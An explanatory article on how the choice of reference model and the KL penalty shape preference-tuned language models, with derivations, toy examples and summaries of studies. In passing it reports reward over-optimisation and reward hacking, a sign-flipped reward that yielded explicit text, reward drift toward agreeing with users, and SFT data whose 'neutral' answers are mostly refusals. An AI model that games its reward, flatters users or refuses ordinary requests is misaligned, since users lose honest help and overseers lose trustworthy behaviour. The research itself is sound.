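# The choice of reference model in preference tuning of language models

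## Preference tuning and the reference model

Preference tuning is a late stage in the training of a language model. People compare the model's responses to the same prompt, and further training makes the kind they preferred more likely. Most methods also use a second, frozen model, called the reference model, and the training objective includes a penalty for moving away from it. In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) called this dependence on the reference model important but under-explored, and noted that the reference is typically the model that the developers are about to tune. The choice of reference matters because the comparisons determine only part of what a response is like, and much of the rest comes from the reference.

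### From text prediction to preferences

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. Researchers call the model a *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and write π(y|x) for the probability that policy π gives to response y after prompt x.

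Training starts with next-token prediction on a very large body of text, which produces a *base model*. Base models continue text, which is often not what a user wants. Fortune (2022) reported that GPT-3, OpenAI's base model at the time, might well respond to a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old by writing more phrases like the request. That is a reasonable prediction, since such a sentence could easily appear in a list of similar ones on a web page. Newer base models behave in much the same way. In *Lecture 1* of a course on post-training, Nathan Lambert gives a large Llama 3.1 base model the words "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The model answers George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona.

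The usual next step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People write good responses to a set of prompts, and training raises the probability of those responses. For the moon landing, someone might write a few plain sentences about astronauts who flew there in a big rocket. The resulting SFT model answers the question. For InstructGPT, the tuned successor to GPT-3, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors and trained on roughly 13,000 prompts at this stage, as described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. But Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that the imitation objective doesn't distinguish serious errors, such as an invented fact, from minor ones, such as an unusual synonym. It also pushes the model toward the poor demonstrations along with the good ones.

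Preference tuning trains a model on judgements of answers instead of demonstrations. Suppose the SFT model produces two answers about the moon landing. Answer A is a short story about astronauts who bounced around on the surface and brought home rocks. Answer B is accurate but full of terms like "lunar module". A labeller picks A. Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to rank four to nine responses at a time, so each prompt yielded 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons.

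A *reward model* turns these comparisons into scores. It is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs one number, r(x, y), for a prompt and a response. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which sets the probability that people prefer A to B at

$$p(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

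The model passes the difference between the two scores through σ, the logistic function, which maps any number to a probability. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, it predicts that people choose A about 73% of the time. The score difference is the log-odds of choosing A, which is the logarithm of the ratio of A's probability to B's. Predictions depend only on this difference, so adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt changes none of them, and a reward has no natural zero. The reward ranks responses to the same prompt, and the quality of that ranking is limited by the comparisons. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

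### The objective and its penalty

With a reward model in hand, the obvious move is to train the policy for the highest expected reward. That goes badly. The policy drifts toward odd texts to which the reward model happens to give high scores, and its variety collapses. So the standard objective subtracts a penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big).$$

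The objective is to find the policy π that maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence of π from the reference policy π_ref. The reward is averaged over prompts x from a dataset D and responses y sampled from π. A larger β keeps the tuned model closer to the reference.

KL divergence (Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how much one distribution differs from another. In preference tuning, it can be estimated by sampling responses from the tuned policy and averaging the logarithm of the ratio between each response's probability under the tuned policy and its probability under the reference. For example, if A and B are the only possible responses, the reference gives each a probability of 50%, and tuning shifts these to 90% and 10%, the divergence is about 0.37 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Swapping the two distributions gives about 0.51 nats, so KL divergence is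 only loosely a "distance".

The same toy case shows the effect of β. With scores of 2 and 1, the reference has an average reward of 1.5 and no penalty, while the tuned policy has an average reward of 1.9. At β = 0.1 the penalty is about 0.04, so the tuned policy still has the higher total. At β = 2 the penalty is 0.74, which lowers the tuned policy's total to 1.16, below the reference's 1.5.

The order of the two distributions matters because the samples come from the tuned policy, so the penalty is heavy when that policy often produces something the reference almost never would. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes this form as the most popular safeguard of its kind in 2026. The reference is most often the instruction-tuned model and sometimes a checkpoint (a saved copy) from an earlier round of reinforcement learning. Lambert reports in *Lecture 10*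 that some recent recipes, mostly for reasoning models and agents, drop the penalty altogether.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one can train the policy directly on the comparisons with this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log \rho(y_w) - \log \rho(y_l)]\big)\Big], \qquad \rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}.$$

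Here D is a dataset of comparisons, each with a prompt x, a winning response y_w and a losing response y_l. The policy being trained is π_θ, with parameters θ. The ratio ρ(y) is the factor by which tuning has changed a response's probability relative to the reference, and β times the logarithm of that factor serves as the reward. Training pushes the winner's factor above the loser's. At the start of training the policy usually equals the reference, so both ratios are 1 and σ gives the winner a probability of 1/2 in every comparison, regardless of which response the reference favoured.

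DPO still depends on the reference model, which appears in the denominators of both probability ratios in the loss, so the loss measures only how the policy has changed from the reference. The size of the change depends on β. Suppose labellers prefer response A to response B 73% of the time. To match that rate exactly at β = 1, the policy must multiply the reference's odds of A over B by about 2.7. At β = 0.1, which Liu and colleagues give as the setting behind two well-known open models (Zephyr and Tulu 2), the factor is about 22,000. When the penalty is weak, a mild human preference can lead to a very large departure from the reference, at least on the pairs that people compared.

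### Where the penalty came from

Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) used the penalty before chatbots did, in *Sequence Tutor*, on small recurrent networks that generated melodies and strings describing molecules. They trained a network on existing examples, froze a copy of it as a "prior policy", and then trained a second network on hand-written rewards, such as rules of music theory, with a penalty for diverging from the prior. (Their formula divides the reward by a constant c, which corresponds to β.) They combined data with rewards because hand-written rewards are often incomplete, and data alone carry biases and miss important rules. They borrowed the mathematics from control theory, where the choice of reference already varied. Of the two algorithms they adapted, one had used the policy from the previous iteration and the other a uniform distribution over actions.

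Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the penalty to language models tuned on human comparisons. Their reference was the pretrained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, which they first trained further on a collection of books for the tasks about style. Without the penalty, the model they tuned for cheerful text produced strings of repeated words like "easily easily easily!". A coding mistake showed even more clearly that the reward determined the content of the text and the reference kept it readable. The mistake reversed the sign of the reward, but it also flipped the penalty, so the model was still pulled toward natural language. Labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model learned to write fluent, sexually explicit text whatever the prompt.

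The same work contains an early hint that the starting model matters as much as the feedback. When Ziegler and colleagues tuned the pretrained model to summarise, it copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles. When they started from a model with supervised training on human summaries, the figures were 6% and 30%, but the summaries were less accurate. They checked 30 summaries per dataset from each model. The supervised start produced 11 accurate summaries on Reddit and 20 on news, against 26 and 29 for the model that copied. Their method also uses the initial model as the reference, so these results cannot separate the effect of the starting point from the effect of the reference.

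Stiennon and colleagues used their SFT model, fine-tuned on Reddit summaries, as the reference. They added the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single type of output and to keep its outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on. Ouyang and colleagues kept this arrangement for InstructGPT, applying the penalty at each token to limit over-optimisation of the reward model. Tuning made the model worse than GPT-3 on some public language benchmarks, but mixing ordinary pretraining text into the training reversed most of the decline. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) adds that this worked better than simply raising β. A larger β can at most hold the model at its reference, here the SFT model, so it could not restore an ability of the base model if supervised fine-tuning had already weakened it.

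### Three readings of the penalty

Researchers still interpret the penalty in three ways. The first treats the reference as a *safe zone*. The reward model learned from responses like the reference's, so its scores should be trusted only for similar responses. Stiennon and colleagues give this as the penalty's second purpose, and Ouyang and colleagues give it as their reason for using the penalty. The second treats the reference as a *prior belief*. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) proved that maximising the objective amounts to updating the reference on the reward as if the reward were evidence. A larger β then means a more modest update, as *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) puts it. The third treats the reference as a *default norm*, a way of behaving that should continue unless people object. Ziegler and colleagues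 came close to this view when they called the penalty part of the definition of their style tasks. They had labellers judge style and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

The readings differ on what would make the penalty unnecessary. If it only keeps the model where the reward scores are reliable, developers could remove it once they had a perfect reward model. Korbak and colleagues argue that it would still be needed, because maximising even a perfect reward alone puts all probability on the single best response, so every child who asked about the moon landing would get the same words. They grant that one might want only the best output for a task like translation, but argue that a full distribution is still useful there, for instance as a measure of the model's uncertainty. On the default-norm reading, a perfect reward would also make the penalty redundant, but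 it would have to cover everything people value in a response, which is much harder to achieve than accuracy on the comparisons they happened to make.

The choice of reference model also depends on whether it is seen as a safe zone, a prior belief or a default norm. If it marks a safe zone, it should be the model whose outputs the labellers compared. Rafailov and colleagues accordingly use the SFT model that generated the comparison data, or fit a substitute to the preferred responses when that model is unavailable. If the reference is a prior belief, it should be well calibrated, which might favour a base model. If it is a default norm, it should behave well. Rafailov and colleagues illustrate the tension between these last two aims with a misconception that half of all people hold. A model that predicts text should reflect how common the misconception is, but an assistant should not assert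 it in half of its answers.

The choice of reference is therefore partly a value judgement, even when developers make it for convenience. The labeller's preference for answer A favours simple words, but it leaves open whether the answer should credit one country or all of humanity, whether it should mention the Cold War, and how long it should be. More comparisons would settle some of these points, but responses have far more features than anyone will ever compare. The reward model still scores each version, but its scores are guesses on points that no comparison covered. Where the resulting differences in reward are small relative to β, the tuned model roughly keeps the reference's odds between versions, because the best policy under the objective is the reference reweighted by exp(r/β).

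With a base model as the reference, those defaults come from the mixture of text in its training data. With an SFT model, they come partly from the people who wrote the demonstrations. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure fits the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labellers and researchers. The same pool of contractors supplied both the demonstrations and the comparisons, so the group shaped the reference as well as the reward. Picking the reference that scores best on a benchmark doesn't avoid the judgement, because a benchmark is another set of comparisons or checks and also leaves most features of a response unexamined.

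## What the penalty keeps from the reference

The best policy under the penalised objective is the reference reweighted by exp(r/β). From this, we can derive exactly what the tuned model keeps from the reference and what the reward overrides.

### The optimal policy

Fix a prompt and drop x from the notation. Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the average reward and the penalty fit under one logarithm:

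$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

The last sum looks like a KL divergence, except that the products in the denominator don't add up to one over all responses. Dividing them by their total, Z, turns them into a proper distribution:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

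The objective then becomes

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term is the same for every policy. KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions coincide, so π\* is the one best policy. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) gives this proof, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula using calculus. Lambert calls π\* the "reward-tilted reference".

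DPO is derived by solving the formula for the reward, which gives r(y) = β log(π\*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z, and substituting this into the Bradley-Terry model. The β log Z term cancels because both responses answer the same prompt.

The reward and β affect π\* only through the ratio r/β, so doubling both leaves π\* unchanged. A β of 0.1 can therefore be a strong penalty with one reward model and a weak one with another whose scores are more spread out.

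### Equal rewards keep the reference's odds

Dividing the formula for a response A by the formula for a response B cancels Z. Taking logarithms gives

$$\log \frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} + \frac{r(A) - r(B)}{\beta}.$$

If the two responses have the same reward, the last term is zero whatever the penalty strength β, so the tuned model has exactly the reference's log-odds between them.

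*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits the penalty into three terms for the case where a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and an incorrect one earns 0. The first term penalizes changing the share of correct answers, the second penalizes rearranging probability among the correct answers, and the third penalizes rearranging it among the incorrect ones. Rearranging probability within either group increases the penalty without increasing the reward, so the best policy keeps the reference's relative probabilities within each group. If a harmless error and a dangerous one both score 0, the tuned model makes both less often, but in the same ratio as the reference.

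Suppose the child's question about the moon landing has only three possible answers. The first credits America in technical words, the second credits all of humanity in technical words, and the third credits America in plain words. Labellers care only about plainness, so the rewards are 1, 1 and 2.

| Policy | America, technical | Humanity, technical | America, plain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
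| Tuned, β = 1 | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Tuned, β = 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| Tuned at β = 1 from a reference of 0.30, 0.60, 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.23 |
| Tuned at β = 1 from a uniform reference | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.58 |

With the original reference, the probabilities of the first two answers have a ratio of 2 to 1 at both values of β. At β = 0.1 the plain answer would get 99.96% of the probability, and the other two would still split the rest 2 to 1. Swapping the first two answers' reference probabilities also swaps their tuned probabilities. The two tuned models then have the same average reward (1.23 at β = 1) and the same divergence from their references, so you couldn't tell from either number that one mostly credits America in its technical answers and the other mostly credits humanity. The same would happen with a majority and a minority opinion that scored the same.

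A uniform reference removes the preference between the first two answers, but it isn't neutral. With real text, a uniform distribution would put almost all of its probability on gibberish. Even among sensible answers, it would favour content that can be worded in more ways.

The result shows that tuning preserves the probability ratios between responses with equal rewards, but not the overall frequency of a trait. In the example, 70% of the reference's answers credit America. After tuning, the share is 74% at β = 1 and 82% at β = 0.5, although no labeller had a view on whether answers should credit America. The trait became more common because the answer with the highest reward happened to have it. Any trait that is correlated with reward can become more common this way, including agreement with the user.

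### The reference as a prior

Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian inference, with π_ref as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence and π\* as the posterior. The match is exact when r is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive and β is 1, because π\* is then the distribution of the reference's texts given that they are inoffensive. Halving β squares the evidence, which has the same effect as observing it twice.

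Sampling from the reference and discarding some responses produces the same distribution. In the moon example at β = 1, one would keep every plain answer and each technical answer with probability 1/e, about 37%. The kept answers appear in the proportions 0.51, 0.26 and 0.23. Korbak and colleagues describe a stricter version for a chatbot that must never curse, which discards every text containing a curse and leaves the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) builds on this equivalence to simulate reinforcement learning for black-box agents.

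If we think of tuning as selection, it's easy to see why it depends on the reference, since selection can change how often a response appears but can't create one. But the Bayesian reading doesn't help much with choosing the reference, because Bayes' rule works with any prior. It also doesn't determine β. A learned reward is a score fitted to comparisons and generally isn't the log probability that a response is good, so there is no reason for β = 1 to be special. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account offers limited guidance on such settings and doesn't yet explain why, in one set of experiments, the average reward rose roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence during training.

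### Why rare good answers stay rare

A response with zero probability under the reference has zero probability under π\*, however large its reward. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that as β approaches zero, the policy concentrates on the best responses the reference can produce, which may not be the best possible responses. DPO has the same limitation because its implicit reward contains the logarithm of a ratio to the reference's probability, which *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes as undefined where that probability is zero and poorly calibrated where it is small.

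Language models normally give every token at least a tiny probability, so very small probabilities matter more than exact zeros. *SAGE* (2026) proves a bound for tasks where only rare outputs earn a reward. If the largest reward is 1 and the reference succeeds with probability p, tuning can move at most (exp(1/β) − 1)p of the total probability. For a one-in-a-million success at β = 0.1, that is about 2%. At β = 0.05 the bound no longer restricts anything, and the formula gives the rare success a probability of 99.8%. A weak enough penalty can therefore make a rare answer very likely in theory, but in practice reinforcement learning has to sample an answer before it can reward it, and it may never sample a one-in-a-million answer.

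Ties are a different matter, since no amount of sampling would help. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, point out that checks on mathematics usually give every correct answer a reward of 1. An unusual correct solution therefore never gains on a common one at the optimum. To catch up, it needs a higher reward. If A is the common solution and B the unusual one, the gap must be

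$$r(B) - r(A) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}.$$

The simulation had two clusters of good outputs, with rewards of 0.75 and 1.0. The better cluster was about seven times less likely under the reference. The equation predicts that the policy will switch to favoring the better cluster when β falls below 0.132, and in the simulation it switched between 0.15 and 0.10.

GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to output a random integer, either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. Across a range of β values and random seeds, all but one of the runs with the ordinary penalty ended up producing only 1s or only 2s. Most settled on 1, which the base model already favoured. These results only partly fit the theory. The optimum keeps the base model's odds between the two answers, so it would still include some 2s unless the base model almost never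 produced them. Because the base model favoured 1, a run that settled on 2 can't have reached the optimum.

To fix this, GX-Chen and colleagues replace the reward of each good response y with r(z) + β log(π_ref(z)/π_ref(y)), where z is a good response that is likely under the reference. This cancels the reference's preferences among good responses and any differences in their rewards, and leaves the rewards of other responses unchanged. If all three moon answers counted as good, their rewards at β = 1 would become 1, 1.69 and 2.79, and each would get a third of the probability. With this change, many runs on the number task produced 1 and 2 almost equally often. The researchers also tested the method on open-ended chat with Qwen3-1.7B, using a second reward model as the judge. Its two versions scored 1.45 and 1.60, against 1.32 for GRPO, a common method that scores several sampled responses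 to a prompt against one another. Both versions also gave more distinct kinds of answer, although a measure of diversity in meaning did not improve. The method replaces the reference's preferences with equal probability for every good response, which is sensible for random numbers but much less obviously right for contested opinions.

### Near ties

Exact ties are common when a program checks the answer and rare when a reward model scores it. A gap of δ between two scores multiplies the reference's odds by exp(δ/β). At β = 0.1, a gap of 0.1 changes the odds by a factor of 2.7. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues call a commonly used value, the same gap changes them by a factor of more than 10⁴³. When the penalty is weak, the reward model's scores can therefore determine the default instead of the reference on points that no labeller compared.

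Responses that are equally good in the respect that matters can also get systematically different scores. In *Style-Debiased DPO*, Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) tried to improve a model's recall of facts by running DPO on pairs of answers, each with a reference answer from the dataset and the model's own answer. They always marked the model's answer as the loser. In about two thirds of the pairs, the model's answer had the facts right and differed only in style. Standard DPO pushed those answers down too, and accuracy did not improve.

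Bias in the preference labels can strengthen the reference's own habits. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites a finding by Zhang and colleagues that annotators tend to favour text to which base models assign high probability, even between equally correct responses. If the reward includes this preference as a term α log π_ref(y), then π\* contains the reference probability raised to the power 1 + α/β. The 1 comes from the penalty and the α/β from the annotators' preference. When α equals β, odds of 2 to 1 under the reference become 4 to 1 if the two responses' rewards are otherwise equal.

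### Losing old behaviour and gaining new

The usual penalty, KL(π‖π_ref), can be much smaller for removing a behaviour than for adding one. If 10% of the reference's answers include a warning, and tuning removes those answers and spreads their probability over the others in proportion to their original probabilities, the divergence is −log 0.9, or about 0.11 nats. If tuning instead takes a behaviour the reference shows once in a million answers and raises it to 10%, the divergence is 0.1 log(0.1/0.000001) + 0.9 log 0.9, or about 1.06 nats.

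| Change | KL(π‖π_ref), the usual penalty | KL(π_ref‖π), the other order |
|---|---|---|
| A behaviour falls from 10% to zero | 0.11 | infinite |
| A behaviour rises from one in a million to 10% | 1.06 | 0.11 |

Removing the warning increases reward by more than the penalty if answers with it score more than about 1.05β below the rest. Adding the new behaviour does so only if answers with it score more than about 10.6β above the rest. The usual penalty therefore discourages new behaviour far more than the loss of old behaviour. It barely protects behaviours that are rare in the reference, since dropping one that appears in 1% of answers adds only 0.01 nats to the KL divergence. With finite rewards, the optimal policy never removes a behaviour completely, but it can make the behaviour negligibly rare.

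This asymmetry is useful for spotting strange new outputs. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) simulated a policy that drifts slightly from a bell-shaped reference, then gave 5% of the policy's probability to an invented behaviour six standard deviations away. The usual divergence rose from 0.04 to 0.75, while the divergence in the other order rose only to 0.09. Moving the invented behaviour further away increased the usual divergence but barely changed the other.

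Researchers call the usual order reverse KL and the other order forward KL. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes a forward penalty as one that acts when the policy gives too little probability to outputs the reference gives probability to. The reverse penalty worked better in the paper's mathematics experiments, although the forward penalty seems the natural choice for preserving old behaviour. GX-Chen and colleagues derived the best policy for the forward penalty, β π_ref(y)/(Λ − r(y)), where Λ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. In the moon example at β = 1, this gives 0.46, 0.23 and 0.32. The plain answer gains more than under the usual penalty, and the ratio between the first two is still 2 to 1. Changing the order of the KL divergence changes how heavily it penalises losses and additions, but answers with equal rewards keep the same odds relative to each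 other as in the reference.

### Whether trained models reach the optimum

All of this describes the best policy, which a training run may not find. In *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested the log-odds result in synthetic worlds where they could compute the right answer exactly. In each world, a hidden process generates a sequence of symbols. The task part of its state determines the reward, and the nuisance part has no effect on it. Li and colleagues pretrained small transformers on these sequences until their predictions were almost perfect, then tuned them to output a symbol from the class that matched the task part. In the main design, symbols in the same class earned the same reward, but the pretrained network favoured one or another depending on the nuisance part. In theory, tuning with the penalty should leave that preference unchanged.

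Tuning mostly kept the reference's preferences between tied symbols. For each network, Li and colleagues plotted the tuned log-odds between tied symbols against the reference's and measured the slope, where 1 means that tuning kept the preference and 0 means that it lost it. With β at 0.04 or more, the slopes lay between 0.93 and 1.02 for GRPO, DPO and reinforcement learning with exact gradients. In other worlds, the DPO slopes ranged more widely, from 0.86 to 1.13.

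Supervised fine-tuning gave a different result at practically the same reward. Li and colleagues compared a network tuned with the penalty at β = 1 (reward 0.691) with one trained on demonstrations (reward 0.693). They changed the nuisance part of the sequence while holding the task part fixed, and measured how far each network's choice moved. The penalised network responded as strongly as the pretrained one. The network trained on demonstrations responded only 15% as strongly, because it had learned to choose between tied symbols as the demonstrator did. It had mostly stopped using the nuisance information, although a simple linear probe could still recover the visible part of that information from its internal activity almost as well as before.

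Without the penalty, the small transformers in the main world collapsed onto one symbol per class, whatever the sequence, even though changing tied preferences earned no extra reward. The slope fell to 0.43 under GRPO and 0.12 with exact gradients. The winning symbol had little to do with the reference's average preference, and in nearly every case it depended on the particular pretrained network rather than on chance during tuning. Under GRPO, the change from collapse to preservation came at a β between 0.003 and 0.02. Li and colleagues note that two earlier recipes used 0.001 and 0.04, on either side of that range, and that most current ones set β to zero.

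Li and colleagues repeated the experiment on two pretrained language models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base. The models read a long stream of six letters, two to a class, and GRPO rewarded only the class of the letter they named. Without the penalty, the models' log-odds between tied letters grew ten to twenty times. Tenfold growth turns odds of 2 to 1 into about 1,000 to 1, and twentyfold growth turns them into about a million to 1. With β at 0.3 or more, the slope returned to between 1.00 and 1.08 within 1,000 steps. At β = 0.04, the log-odds first overshot six- to ninefold, and in the one run the researchers continued, they came back somewhere between steps 4,000 and 10,000. A developer who stopped at 1,000 steps with this β would have had a model that greatly exaggerated the reference's preferences, even though the optimum preserves them.

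These are the most direct tests of the log-odds result, but they are narrow. Each decision was a single symbol rather than a long response, and the language models came from one family and had at most 4 billion parameters. Nobody has measured how large the effect is on ordinary tasks. Without the penalty, neither the small transformers nor the Qwen models kept their original preferences between tied options. The small transformers lost theirs while the Qwen models exaggerated theirs, and Li and colleagues can't explain the difference.

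The experiments used the exact KL divergence over the available choices, which is feasible with a handful of symbols. For whole responses, developers must estimate it from samples, and Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, found that common ways of doing so don't optimise the intended objective. The simplest estimate is the log-ratio between the two models' probabilities. Subtracting it from the reward gives the correct gradient on average, but adding it directly to the training loss gives an average gradient of zero, so the penalty exerts no systematic pull toward the reference at any β. When Shah and colleagues trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on mathematics this way, some of the runs became unstable. The version popular in GRPO, which puts a different estimate in the loss, trained stably, but its gradient is also biased, and GX-Chen and colleagues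 note that it may amount to a forward penalty. If so, the optimum should still keep the reference's odds between tied responses, but the penalty would discourage losing old behaviour more than adding new behaviour, the reverse of the textbook objective.

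## Base model, instruction-tuned model or earlier checkpoint as the reference

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes the SFT model as the standard reference. Other models could be used instead, and the choice would affect what is preserved in the tuned model. A base model would preserve the range of its training text, an SFT model the tone and choices of its demonstrations, an earlier checkpoint whatever that stage of training had achieved, and another company's model that company's choices. There is fairly good evidence about what these models contain, but much less about the effects of swapping one reference for another.

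### What a base model would keep

Base models are less predictable than the models tuned from them. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compares the Llama 3.1 base model with four tuned versions, at 8 and 70 billion parameters. Three came from successive stages of the open Tulu 3 recipe (SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning), and the fourth was Meta's instruct model.

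West and Potts asked each model for a random integer from 0 to 10 until they had 1,500 valid answers. No model's answers were uniform, but by a standard statistical measure the tuned models' were roughly ten or more times further from uniform than the base model's. The tuned models strongly favoured 7, which people also pick too often when they try to be random. The base model's most frequent answer was also 7, by a much smaller margin, so the bias probably came from the training text and later training stages amplified it.

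A game of hide and seek gave the clearest comparison between stages. The model picks a hiding place, and an opponent who can see the model's probabilities searches the place the model is most likely to pick. The score is the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses.

| Player | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random play | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Base model | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tulu, after SFT | −18.2 | 6.2 |
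| Tulu, after DPO | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu, full recipe | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Llama Instruct | −13.0 | −38.0 |

In hide and seek, SFT caused more than half of the drop in variety between the base model and the DPO model. In rock-paper-scissors, variety also fell at each stage, but DPO reduced it at least twice as much as SFT did. An SFT reference can preserve only the variety that remains after SFT, and in hide and seek little remained.

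West and Potts also held small poetry contests on four topics, with five poems per model in each. Human judges picked a base-model poem as the most original every time, but never as the most pleasant and only once as their favorite. Across the contests, preference was correlated with pleasantness (0.34) but not with originality (−0.08). If that pattern holds more widely, training on ordinary preference comparisons won't restore originality, and a model would have to get it from its reference.

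Using a base model as the reference would preserve the faults of the training text, such as ethnic prejudice, along with its variety. Unpredictability is also not always desirable. West and Potts note that mixed strategies are mostly useful in competitive and possibly deceptive settings, so losing them may make a model safer.

### What supervised fine-tuning settles

SFT gives a model opinions as well as a style. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) traced how four base models (Llama 3 3B and 8B, and Qwen 3 4B and 8B) acquired stances on contested topics during tuning. The test had 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration, abortion and the death penalty, adapted from prompts by people in 75 countries. At each checkpoint the model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral.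 Two of the researchers checked 100 of these judgements and found 92% agreement.

The models' stances depended heavily on the SFT data. Bhatia and colleagues used two popular datasets: WildChat, which contains real conversations with GPT-3.5, and Alpaca, which contains instructions and answers written by an older OpenAI model. After training on WildChat, the smaller Llama model's neutral answers on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, with most of the change in the first tenth of training. After training on Alpaca, neutral answers rose by only 1 point and supportive ones by 15. These shifts match the stances in the datasets, as about 72% of the relevant WildChat examples are neutral and 67% of the Alpaca ones are supportive.

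Developers mostly choose these datasets to teach instruction following and don't notice the opinions in them. In a sample of 500 neutral WildChat examples, 62% were refusals rather than balanced answers. A developer who trains a model on WildChat and then freezes it as the reference is therefore anchoring the new model partly to GPT-3.5's refusals.

Bhatia and colleagues then ran preference tuning on two common datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. They used DPO, PPO (the reinforcement learning algorithm used to train InstructGPT) and SimPO, a loss that has no reference model. In most cases the models' stances stayed close to where they were after SFT. The preferred and rejected responses in both datasets usually take nearly the same stance and differ in length, tone or wording, so the comparisons contain little information about values.

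Some changes that the paper calls minimal are not that small, however. On UltraFeedback, support for climate action rose by 20 points under PPO and 27 under SimPO. The penalty also can't be the only reason stances were stable elsewhere, because SimPO has no such penalty and often left them nearly unchanged. A model's initial stance may persist if the training data contains no evidence against it.

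Bhatia and colleagues built preference data in which the two responses differed in values, to test the effect of clearer evidence. Another model wrote a supportive and an opposing response to each of 9,453 prompts. The supportive response always won in one version of the data, and the opposing response always won in the other. The table gives the percentage-point change in the share of answers taking the winning side, for the smaller Llama model after SFT on WildChat.

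| Topic and winning side | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration, support | 0 | +53 | +15 |
| Immigration, oppose | +8 | +46 | +2 |
| Abortion, support | −1 | +84 | +43 |
| Abortion, oppose | +1 | +90 | 0 |
| Climate action, support | +5 | +44 | +24 |
| Climate action, oppose | +4 | +57 | +2 |

Preference tuning can therefore overturn the stances a model learned in SFT, at least with DPO. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that PPO preserves these stances because of its KL penalty, while DPO amplifies those the SFT model already leans toward and only partly overrides the others. Their 4-billion-parameter Qwen model fits this account of DPO well, since it moved 56 points toward support for immigration but only 16 toward opposition. The Llama results on abortion don't fit it, because DPO moved the model almost all the way in either direction.

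The comparison between algorithms is weaker evidence. DPO's learning rate was 20 times that of PPO and SimPO, which could account for much of its larger effect. PPO's effect was also not always small. In one of the other models, it raised opposition on economic policy by 54 points. A smaller β let PPO move stances further, as expected from the theory. The paper describes the reverse for DPO, which contradicts the loss it uses.

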